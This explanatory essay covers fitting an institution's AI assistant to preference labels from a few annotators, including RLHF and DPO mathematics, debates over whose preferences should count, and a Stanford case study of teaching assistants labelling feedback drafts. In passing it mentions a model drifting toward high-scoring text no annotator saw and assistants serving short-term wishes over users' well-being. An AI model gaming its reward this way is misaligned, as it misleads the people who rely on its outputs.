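# Aligning an assistant to one institution with preference labels from a few annotators

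## How do preference labels fit an assistant to one institution?

A university, hospital or court that deploys an AI assistant usually starts with a general-purpose language model and wants it to answer in the institution's own way. One method is to show some staff two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and repeat this a few thousand times. Each recorded choice is a *preference label*. The people who choose are *annotators*, and all the annotators for one assistant form its *panel*. The institution then trains the model to favour answers like the chosen ones over those like the rejected ones.

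Developers used large paid workforces to build ChatGPT and Claude with this method. An institution has far fewer people available to label answers, and its assistant learns whatever standard of a good answer they apply. That standard may differ from the institution's policy, from what its users want and from what most people would choose.

### What a label records

Our running example is an invented university that builds an assistant for student questions. A registrar, an academic adviser and a communications officer make up the panel, and together they produce 3,000 labels. One prompt reads, "It's week nine. Can I still drop statistics?" The model drafts two replies. The short one gives the deadline, which passed on Friday of week eight, and links the petition form for late withdrawal. The long one has the same facts, adds a sentence of sympathy, explains how a withdrawal and a failing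 grade each affect a transcript, and suggests talking to an adviser. The registrar clicks on the short one.

The training data now contain the prompt, the short reply as "chosen" and the long reply as "rejected", but not her reason for the choice. She may have applied any *criterion* (a named quality used to judge answers, such as accuracy, conciseness or engagement) or a mix of several. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong. Some interfaces also record how strongly the annotator prefers one answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this, but reduced each rating to a win or loss before training.

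Comparisons are practical because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But human comparisons are expensive to buy. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and many teams now avoid human labels altogether. Lambert reports that a strong AI model judges the answers in most of the popular public datasets.

The best-documented group of human judges is still the one that labeled data for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom OpenAI hired through two outside firms after a screening test. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases.

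The invented university does the same, with one person labeling each pair and 1,000 pairs per person. At two minutes a pair, each of the three annotators works for about 33 hours. The resulting 3,000 pairs make a small dataset, but not an unreasonably small one. InstructGPT's comparisons covered 33,000 prompts, while Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a public set of about 7,000 pairs, which they describe as small but high-quality.

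### From predicting text to answering questions

A developer first trains a language model on a large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues a text instead of answering it. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with only this training, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, fragments of legislation and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, replies in two sentences with the name and the dates of his two terms.

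The classic route from the one to the other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, it takes four steps:

1. The developer trains the model on text, as above. This is pretraining.
2. Annotators write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts here.
3. Annotators compare answers that the model has produced. From their labels a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give every answer a score. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.
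4. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters but had been through only the first step of training. Most of the judges were the project's own labellers, so the comparison mainly shows how closely training can fit a model to a panel's preferences.

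### From comparisons to scores

Step three needs a rule that turns wins and losses into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, long before anyone had a chatbot to train. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two answers, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

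where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts. If one adds 10 to the scores of both replies to the statistics student, nothing changes, so a score on its own carries no meaning.

The developer fits the reward model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over all the labels, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser).

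A reward model compresses everything an annotator cares about into a single number. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* includes helpfulness and honesty among the qualities compressed this way. Standard methods also use that number for the whole panel, assuming that all annotators share one set of preferences. When they don't, the model tends to lean towards the majority, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025).

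### What the reference model and beta do

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that annotators compared. If step four chased the score without limit, the model could drift into text that scores well and that no annotator has ever seen, or settle on one high-scoring answer for everything. Developers therefore add a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

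Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the answers the model produces. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities over answers differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The developer picks the number $\beta$ (beta), which sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

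This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. $Z(x)$ only rescales these products so that they add up to one.

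The value of $\beta$ strongly affects how often the assistant gives each reply. Suppose that only the two replies to the statistics student are possible, that the reference model gives the long one 80% of the time, and that the short one scores higher by 1. With the same labels, and so the same scores, the short reply's share rises from 20% to about 40% when $\beta=1$, to 65% when $\beta=0.5$, and to 99.98% when $\beta=0.1$.

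A university would most likely start with a model that a company has already trained on labels from the company's own annotators, rather than pretrain one itself. With that model as the reference, a large $\beta$ keeps the assistant close to those annotators' preferences as well as to the model's general competence.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF as described requires a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage, which is costly and often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both. Rafailov and colleagues ran the exact solution backwards: given a trained model and its reference model, one can work out which scores would have produced it,

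$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer that nobody can afford to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. The term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that contains no reward model:

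$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log g(y_w)-\log g(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],\qquad g(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labels, 3,000 of them at the university, and $\mathbb{E}$ now means the average over that set.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training, and $\theta$ stands for the internal weights that training adjusts.
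- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, so $g(y)$ is the factor by which training has made answer $y$ more or less probable.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are as before.

When training starts, the two models are identical, so the factor $g$ is 1 for both answers, the difference between the logarithms is 0, and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the registrar's short reply more probable relative to the long one, with each measured against the reference model. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have more influence on each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

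In DPO, $\beta$ sets how far the model has to move to express a preference of a given strength. To imply a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the short reply, the model must shift the odds between the two replies by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so a factor of 22,000 spread over a 200-token answer is about 5% per token. Gao and colleagues, following earlier work, set $\beta$ at 0.01. Lambert's practical rule, in *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject, is that the model barely moves with a large $\beta$, while with a small one it can stray and overfit its training signal.

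In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Meta later used it for Llama 3 Instruct. DPO is the natural choice for an institution with a small technical team because it needs less computing power than RLHF and is easier to get working. But the choice of algorithm may not matter much. Lambert judges it far less important than the starting model and the data, which at the university consist of three people's preference labels.

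An institution can also shape an assistant by supplying its own documents, such as the course catalogue and the regulations, for the model to consult or train on. Staff can write example answers for the model to imitate, as in the second step of RLHF. They can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Preference labels are most useful when staff can recognise a good answer more easily than they can describe one.

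### Three targets

Nothing described so far determines what "better" means when an annotator picks a response. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted their model to their contractors' preferences and to their own, since they wrote the contractors' instructions. They do not claim that these were the right people to fit it to. They also distinguish the organisation that trains a model from the customers who build products with it, the people who use those products, and the wider public. The interests of these groups can differ. For example, a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

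Aligning an assistant to a single institution requires separating three targets. *What people in general prefer* is the answer a broad sample of the public, with no stake in the university, would choose from a pair. *What the institution expects* is the answer it is prepared to stand behind, given its rules and duties. *What its users want* is the answer the students who ask would find most useful.

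People in general, the university and the student want different replies to the question about dropping statistics in week nine. People in general would probably like the long reply, which is kind and gives its reasons. The university expects a reply that gives the deadline and the form but doesn't predict how a petition will turn out, because a student could later hold the university to that prediction. The student wants that prediction, including whether petitions in week nine ever succeed and which reasons the committee accepts. Neither draft on the registrar's screen contains it, so no label on this pair can teach the assistant to give it.

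An annotator's choice of the short reply would look the same in the data whether she chose as an ordinary reader, as an officer of the university or on the student's behalf. The university can specify which role to take in its *annotation guidelines*, the written instructions for annotators, but the DPO loss has no term for that role. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) say that the organisation building the application must be able to explain whose preferences went in and how it weighed them.

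## Whose preferences should an assistant serving one community reflect?

Alignment researchers mostly leave this question open. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on "value alignment" against a fixed list of questions. They found that 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, 82% use preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% name no specific group whose values the AI should follow. They had collected 576 papers that cite at least one of four much-cited papers, including the InstructGPT paper, and excluded any that mention value alignment only in passing, so the papers they kept were the most likely to contain a definition.

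The percentages are imprecise. Two of the co-authors read each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defines value and 80% of the time on whether it states whose values it means. Smart and colleagues report an average agreement of about 85%, but agreement across the fifteen questions in their table averages 70%. Other readers might have reached a figure roughly ten points above or below 79%, but a large majority of papers would still lack a definition.

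Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that "alignment" is an empty signifier, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word that people with different aims can rally around because nobody has fixed its meaning. Everyone can support an AI aligned with human values until a developer has to write annotation guidelines and hire annotators. The developer then has to decide whose values the AI should reflect.

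Kirk and colleagues separate two choices that a developer makes at that point. The first is whether the qualities to judge are broad ("which reply is better?") or specific ("which is more concise?"). The second is whether their definitions are prescriptive, with guidelines that fix one meaning, or descriptive, with each annotator free to supply her own. Although a descriptive design looks open to everyone's view, a small and unrepresentative group often does the interpreting, and its local standard can then pass for a universal one. Kirk and colleagues take no position on who should have a voice and ask only that builders declare whose voice they used. To do this honestly, the invented university would name a registrar, an academic adviser and a communications officer rather than describe its assistant as "aligned with our community's values".

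### Five candidates

The university's leaders have the most obvious claim, because they can make commitments on the institution's behalf and have to put things right when a wrong reply makes a student miss a deadline. But their interests differ from those of the people they lead. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) describes a hypothetical public research university that buys a tutoring assistant from a vendor. The university officially calls the assistant a complement to human tutors, but in its internal planning documents it anticipates savings on graduate-student labour. Annotators who applied that leadership's standard might well favour replies that discourage students from asking for a human.

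Expert staff know things that nobody else on campus does, such as how late petitions work or what a failing grade does to a transcript. Their expertise doesn't cover questions such as how much sympathy a reply should contain, but they can easily go on judging those too. Sarkar and Faik list "technocratic gatekeeping" among the risks of letting a profession set the terms.

The assistant exists for its daily users, and they can tell better than anyone whether a reply solved their problem. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that an assistant that sees only users' revealed preferences, meaning what they choose in the moment, may serve their short-term goals at the expense of their long-term well-being. For example, a student struggling with statistics may prefer the reply that does the problem set. Daily users are also a selected group, because students who were put off by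 the assistant have stopped using it and so have no say.

An assistant can also harm people who never use it. In Sarkar and Faik's case, these are the graduate tutors. The vendor trained the assistant on their past exchanges with students, and it may replace them. Their association objects to both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers two reasons to give extra weight to the people a harm would affect most directly: it is fair, and they tend to know more about the harm. But preference labels are poorly suited to this kind of claim, because choosing between two replies about a withdrawal deadline cannot express the view that the university should not have used the tutors' work. The tutors need a seat on the committee that decides whether and how to build the assistant more than they need a place on the panel of annotators.

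That leaves the wider public, which pays for a public university and whose norms limit what any campus group may build into an assistant. Some of those norms are fairly clear. Among the respondents in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% opposed an AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users, and some suspected designers, companies, governments or religious bodies of being behind such bias. The same objection could apply to an assistant that promotes the university's own summer courses. But the respondents disagree on other norms. Some say that an AI should never refuse a topic, while others want it to keep its answers suitable for children. Members of the public also know nothing about late withdrawal at this university, so the university can use their views to rule out some replies but not to choose between two accurate ones.

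Adding up votes from all five groups would not determine whose preferences the assistant should reflect, because the groups have different kinds of claims. A leader's accountability does not replace a registrar's knowledge, and neither shows how a reply reads to a worried student.

### Users who cannot leave

An institution can't assume that people who keep using its assistant approve of it. Someone who dislikes a commercial chatbot's manner can try another, but a student who needs to withdraw from a course has to deal with the university she attends, and a patient on a ward has to deal with the hospital.

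Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, offers a theory of what such users are owed. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who holds discretionary power over another person's interests and must use it for that person. Lange finds three features of this relationship between the developer of an AI assistant and its long-term users:

- The developer keeps making choices that affect the user's health, time, attention and ability to decide.
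- The user can't inspect the training data or the monitoring, and so can't protect herself.
- Over months of use she comes to rely on the developer's judgement.

These features alone don't create the duty, since an employer has similar power over employees without being their fiduciary. The duty arises from an undertaking, in which the developer presents the assistant as acting for the user, through its design if not in a contract, and the user reasonably relies on that. The developer then owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach these duties even if no user is harmed. Even users who can leave are weakly protected, because leaving doesn't prevent the developer from making choices for reasons unrelated to users' welfare.

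Lange has commercial developers in mind, so extending the theory to a university is an inference. Under one of his rules, which supports this inference, the duties fall on whoever exercises the control, and parties who share the control share the duties. A university that supplies preference labels decides part of what the assistant optimises for, and would owe its students loyalty in that part. In Sarkar and Faik's example, the vendor controls the preference data, the safety principles and the benchmarks, while the university can adjust only system prompts and access. Most of the duty of loyalty would then rest with a company that the students did not choose.

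The theory fits some cases better than others. Lange's criteria are extended use, personal disclosure and continuity. A tutoring assistant that accompanies a student through a degree meets all three, but a tool for looking up deadlines hardly qualifies. Staff who have to use the university's assistant may have as little choice as students, but their claim under the theory is weaker because employment is not in itself a fiduciary relationship.

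Loyalty to students doesn't require the university to use them as annotators, because it concerns their interests, which an adviser might judge better than they do. It would forbid the university to favour replies that discourage petitions in order to save staff time. But it doesn't settle how the university should choose when a reply that suits one student confuses another, a type of conflict that Lange leaves for later work.

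### Three things a label can be

Once the university has chosen its annotators, it still has to decide what their labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, FAccT 2026) distinguishes three answers, which apply to DPO as much as to RLHF.

Under *extension*, annotators stand in for the designers in cases the designers have no time to judge. The correct label is the one the designers would have given, and the designers may overrule an annotator whenever they disagree. OpenAI's researchers took this view of the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT.

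Under *evidence*, an annotator's label is a reason for the designers to change their minds. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or about what the community believes or prefers, such as whether people would find a reply offensive. Annotators can supply the second kind if they are good judges of other people's views or belong to a representative sample. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in this category because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd.

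Under *authority*, a label counts because of who gave it. The designers have a reason to act on it even if they think it mistaken, much as the losing side has a reason to accept the result of a vote. Being hired to compare replies does not give annotators this authority. Coyne argues that they must be a random or representative selection of the population, and that the organisation must agree to be bound by them. They then act as a "mini-legislature". His example is jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a practitioner choose which groups determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions. The example is odd because a legislature is not very independent of the designer if the designer picks its members.

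Each role calls for a different way of running the panel:

| Role of the label | Whom to select | What to ask | How to validate | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would; drop those who diverge | Which reply best fits our policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels; measure agreement among annotators | Take one winner and treat dissent as noise |
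| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement among annotators | One winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about the community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people here find this offensive? | Use neither the designers' labels nor agreement | Keep the share of annotators on each side |
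| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the assistant be able to give this reply? | Use neither the designers' labels nor agreement | Needs an argument about fairness; majority rule is the usual starting point |

The last column treats disagreement about facts differently from disagreement about the community's views. Disagreement about facts is error, and voting can remove some of it. Coyne appeals here to Condorcet's jury theorem. If three registrars each get a question right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. (If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.) When the question is what the community thinks, the university wants to know how opinion is split. If 55% of students find the sympathetic reply patronising, a single label of "patronising" discards the views of the other 45%.

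The university has one person label each pair, so it has nothing to combine under any of the four and can't measure agreement. The only check in the table it can still use is comparison with the designers' own labels, which belongs to extension. By collecting one label per pair to save money, the university has in effect chosen that role for its annotators.

### Mixing the roles

Authority and extension contradict each other, because screening annotators for agreement with the designers, or overriding them afterwards, destroys the independence that their authority depends on. Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because the designers' opinion and the facts are different standards. Coyne allows an exception when the designers want only for the assistant to track the facts or the community's judgement, in which case they should select annotators who can do that. For instance, a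 provost might decide that replies should be clear by students' own standards. The university would then extend her judgement by asking students, and dropping those who disagree with her about what is clear would make no sense.

Evidence and authority combine more easily. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund, in which we have reason to accept a verdict both because jurors tend to get it right and because the court drew them at random. The reasons for combining evidence and authority determine what the mixture implies for the design of a panel.

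Coyne names three ways in which projects go wrong when they mix roles without noticing. They can overlap.

*Self-defeat* means that parts of the process work against each other. For example, a developer might recruit annotators to represent community standards and then remove those who disagree with its own staff, or deliberately recruit people who experience different harms and then average their answers.

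*Fragmentation* comes from vague instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". That leaves open whether they should follow company policy, their own understanding of those words or the community's, and different annotators will choose differently. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, but he has no experimental evidence for it.

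*Misattribution* is a mismatch between how an organisation publicly describes its process and how the process works. Coyne considers it especially serious because a company can credit experts or representatives with decisions it mostly controls, and so appear less answerable for any resulting harm.

All three problems could occur with the university's panel. If its only guideline is "choose the better reply", the registrar might judge as an officer of the university, the adviser might take the student's side, and the communications officer might consider how the reply would look in a screenshot. The 3,000 labels would then mix three standards, with no record of which label follows which. If the project lead invited the adviser in order to hear the student's side, discarding some of her labels as too soft would be self-defeating. The university would also misattribute the result if its website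 then credited "the preferences of our community".

Sarkar and Faik describe a "hijacked logic", which is close to misattribution. An organisation adopts the language of a commitment, such as community participation, but still decides by other criteria. Their three tests would help an outsider detect this: whether the commitment lasts, whether it shapes evaluation and governance or only a few isolated decisions, and whether the organisation has a way to resolve conflicts between the commitment and its main aims.

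### Which role for which question

Coyne chooses among extension, evidence and authority mainly by what makes an answer right. When the standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as with factual accuracy, he recommends evidence about the facts. His example is a medication dose, which designers are no better placed to judge than annotators. Offensiveness depends on what a community finds offensive, so deciding whether to reproduce a popular song's offensive words requires evidence about the community's views. Style, such as an excited or neutral tone, has no independent standard, so he assigns it to extension, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. He recommends authority for political controversy. Because one criterion may need experts and another a random sample, he advises developers to run a separate pipeline for each.

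The recommendation on political controversy is the weakest. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He grants that the question has a factual answer but thinks that whether the model should state it needs democratic input. But the same distinction applies to any fact that enough people dispute, and even a representative panel could vote for silence about something true. Some limit on what the panel may decide seems necessary, and Coyne says only that annotators' discretion need not be unlimited.

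He writes about companies that develop models, so applying his argument to the university is again an inference. The registrar can settle whether the deadline fell on Friday of week eight, since that is a matter of fact, but whether the added sentence of sympathy comes across as kind or patronising depends on students' views. The present panel is badly placed to supply those views, because its three administrators are not a sample of the student body and nobody has tested how well they can predict students' reactions.

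How often petitions in week nine succeed is a matter of fact, but whether the assistant should tell students is a matter of university policy. Annotators can apply that policy to new cases once someone has set it. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT could take hard cases to the researchers who ran the project, so they knew whose judgement to follow. This is less clear at the university, where the IT office may run the training, the registrar's office applies the rules and the provost is responsible for both. Unless one of them states a policy, each annotator will apply her own.

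Giving annotators authority suits cases in which reasonable people disagree and the leadership is a party to the dispute, such as how the assistant should discuss a strike by graduate tutors. The three staff members have no authority in Coyne's sense, because they are not representative and the university never agreed to be bound by their judgments. But a university could meet his conditions more easily than a company with users worldwide. It can draw names at random from a complete list of its students and staff, and it may have elected bodies that can approve the arrangement.

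### Does ownership settle the tone?

Coyne argues from property rights that designers should decide a model's style. How the model talks can affect the company's reputation, and the company may also have an interest in free speech. He says other people lack standing on tone, so the company has no moral need to consult them about it.

Part of this carries over to a public university. The assistant speaks under the university's name and students will treat its replies as official, so the university has as much reason as any company to care how they sound.

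The claim about standing does not apply to a public university, which holds its property for a public purpose, much as a trustee holds a fund. A trustee has a duty to use the fund for its beneficiaries, who are entitled to ask what she is doing. Students have that kind of standing, and they can't take their question about statistics to another registrar. If a vendor owns the underlying model, the same argument from property rights would also put the vendor's taste in tone above the university's, and few people on campus would accept ownership as a reason for that.

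Coyne's argument that extension keeps responsibility in one place is stronger. When annotators apply a standard that the university has declared, the university can't blame them for the result. This gives the university a reason to set the tone itself, but it also obliges the university to explain its choice to students, which ownership would not. Coyne acknowledges that extension risks paternalism, since a few people decide for everyone. For the wording of a reply about deadlines, the university can easily reduce that risk by asking some students. A private hospital is more like Coyne's developers, because it owns its assistant in the ordinary sense, but its patients depend on it just as heavily.

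### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people with a stake in an assistant should negotiate standards that suit its role, and the assistant should follow those standards rather than any group's preferences. People's preferences shift with context, with what others around them want and with what they have learned to put up with.

They point out that annotators rarely report their own preferences anyway. The registrar, who does not want to drop statistics herself, picks the short reply because she judges it better *as a reply to a student*, which they call a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. Her label is information about a standard, which she may apply well or badly.

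This matters when an institution adds up preference labels. In their example, most users would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. A vote among those users would measure their enjoyment but wouldn't show that the model ought to produce the stories, and one might reasonably give copyright holders a veto. The university would face the same problem if it asked students whether they would like the assistant to write their essays.

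Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good general-purpose assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. Faced with a hard choice, it informs the person and lets her decide. It respects her values, which may take priority over her immediate request, and it respects other people too. For the student in week nine, this would mean giving her the deadline, the petition form, the grounds that the committee accepts and the consequences of withdrawing or failing, and letting her decide. Norms like these have an advantage over comparison, because a registrar comparing two drafts has to prefer one, but a registrar applying a norm can fault both for leaving out the grounds.

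This view is fairly close to Coyne's evidence model, with labels treated as evidence about the standards of the role. It still leaves open whose judgement counts, because people disagree about what a role requires. Some advisers think their job is to keep students enrolled, while others think it is to help them leave a course in time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that nobody could reasonably reject, and if actual agreement is out of reach, they would accept norms that people *would* agree to. At a university, somebody in the administration will probably have to work out what those norms are, so the claims of the five candidates come up again. This is still an improvement, because students can object to a stated norm more easily than to 3,000 clicks.

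Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that when parties disagree, each can run its own assistant if that assistant places little burden on others. The law school and the medical school, for example, could have tutoring assistants with quite different manners. But every student's petition for late withdrawal goes to the same committee, so the registrar, the advisers and the students have to agree on what the assistant should tell students about it.

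## Who has judged the answers in assistants built for one institution?

Developers of real institutional assistants have mostly used judges who were already available, such as teaching assistants with homework to grade or school students visiting an open day. The published accounts come from researchers who built their own systems, and a university that buys an assistant from a vendor may leave no comparable record of who judged its answers.

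### Teaching assistants who label while they grade

The best-described case is a tool that drafts homework feedback for a large university probability course. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), all at Stanford, wanted the tool to write like the course's own teaching assistants (TAs). It is not used for grading, and a TA approves all its feedback before students see it.

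For each student's answer, the TA sees two drafts of feedback, one from the course's own model and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers trained the course's model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. The TA can send a draft unchanged, edit it or write her own feedback. If she sends a draft unchanged, that produces one preference label, which ranks it above the other draft. If she edits a draft or writes her own feedback, that produces two labels, which rank her text above each of the drafts. Once she and her colleagues have graded the assignment, the researchers train the model on the labels with DPO, and the new version drafts feedback for the next assignment. A round of training used 1,408 labels on average and took about seven hours on three graphics processors.

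Woodrow and colleagues describe no annotation guidelines. They want the model to learn the staff's terminology, rigour and way of explaining from the feedback that TAs are willing to send. Coyne's three roles do not fit this case well. The researchers did not ask the TAs to apply the researchers' own standard, so the labels hardly extend the designers' judgement, and the TAs represent only the teaching staff. Their labels are best read as evidence of what the staff want.

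The system ran in two offerings of the course, the first with 330 students and 15 TAs, the second with 289 students and 13 TAs, but fewer people shaped each version of the model. Each assignment had two to four problems, and a single TA graded each problem. If that TA handled every student's answer to the problem, then two to four people supplied all the labels for a round, about as many as sit on the invented university's panel. Woodrow and colleagues acknowledge that individual graders' tastes could affect the choices. They do not report how often TAs agreed, and with one grader per problem they had no second set of choices to compare.

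The TAs' choices in four rounds were as follows:

| Round | Offering | TA's own text | Course model's draft | GPT-4o's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 71.2% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| 2 | First | 49.2% | 29.7% | 21.1% |
| 3 | Second | 68.9% | 16.3% | 14.8% |
| 5 | Second | 58.7% | 27.5% | 13.8% |

In round 1, the course's model had been trained only to imitate feedback from earlier terms. DPO began in round 2. Round 4 can't be compared with the other rounds because a formatting bug hid the equations in students' answers from both models and the researchers had data for only two problems.

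When TAs used a draft, they chose the course model's 43% of the time in round 1, and 58%, 52% and 67% of the time in the next three rounds. This is consistent with the model learning what the staff liked. But the assignments and graders changed from round to round, so the overall increase could also come from easier problems or from TAs who were easier to please.

In every round, the TAs' most common choice was to use neither draft as it stood. Feedback in a TA's own words counts as two labels and a choice between drafts as one, so by the shares in the table, a TA had written the winning text in roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of the labels. The model therefore learned more from what the TAs wrote than from their choices between drafts. When both drafts leave something out, a TA can add it and so train the model on it, but the registrar at the invented university can't.

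### The comparison with GPT-4o

Woodrow and colleagues also ran a blind comparison outside the classroom. Ten evaluators, all current or former staff of the course, judged 20 pairs of feedback texts for each of three problems. Some pairs compared GPT-4o with the DPO model from round 4, and others compared it with the imitation-only model. Neither version of the course's model had seen these students' answers before.

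They rated each text from 1 to 5 for insightfulness (whether it gave meaningful information and guidance) and naturalness (how human it sounded). Then they chose the text closer to their own teaching preferences, or marked both as inappropriate for students. They chose the DPO model's feedback more often than GPT-4o's (56.8% against 40.2%, p = 0.007) and rejected both 3.0% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale this is a modest lead of about 0.35. The DPO model also scored higher for insightfulness, at 3.13 against 2.79 for GPT-4o and 2.82 for the imitation-only model, but naturalness did not differ significantly.

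Evaluators who preferred the DPO model's text said it was more specific, more encouraging and more useful for the next step, and described GPT-4o's text as generic and occasionally harsh. Those who preferred GPT-4o's text liked its conciseness and clarity, and found the DPO model's text wordy or awkward.

An 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o after a few rounds of about 1,400 labels each. This is impressive, but the model won by the standards of the course's staff, who had also trained it. The evaluation of InstructGPT had the same limitation. Woodrow and colleagues don't report how often the ten evaluators agreed, although all of them worked from the same fixed set of student answers.

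The 3% rejection rate for pairs is also hard to reconcile with the course, where TAs set aside both drafts between 49% and 71% of the time. The two measures differ, because a TA may rewrite a text that she would not call inappropriate. Many TAs probably did this, perhaps to keep their own voice. If so, their labels reflect personal style as well as judgements about what a student needs, and DPO cannot separate the two.

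Woodrow and colleagues added two automated checks with *critic models*, language models that grade a text against a rubric, using GPT-4o as the grader in both. On a rubric from earlier research, with scores from 0 to 1, the DPO model beat GPT-4o on correctness (0.93 to 0.86), positive tone (0.99 to 0.91), keeping the solution hidden (0.98 to 0.97) and the overall score (0.72 to 0.66). It did worse at suggesting improvements, scoring 0.16 against 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for the TAs' own feedback, although the human evaluators had praised its suggestions. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the rubric was designed for feedback on wrong answers, while the course also gives feedback on right ones. The DPO model also scored higher overall than the TAs (0.72 to 0.68), although the TAs usually preferred their own words to its drafts.

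The second critic, GPT-4o, used criteria that Woodrow and colleagues chose themselves: accuracy, helpfulness and assertiveness, meaning how confidently and specifically a text refers to the student's work. It was 7 times as likely to class GPT-4o's feedback as inaccurate and 8.73 times as likely to class it as unhelpful, with little difference in assertiveness. Because GPT-4o was grading its own work, any bias towards itself would have made these differences smaller. But its helpfulness ratings are only estimates, and Woodrow and colleagues did not study how students used the feedback or whether it improved their learning.

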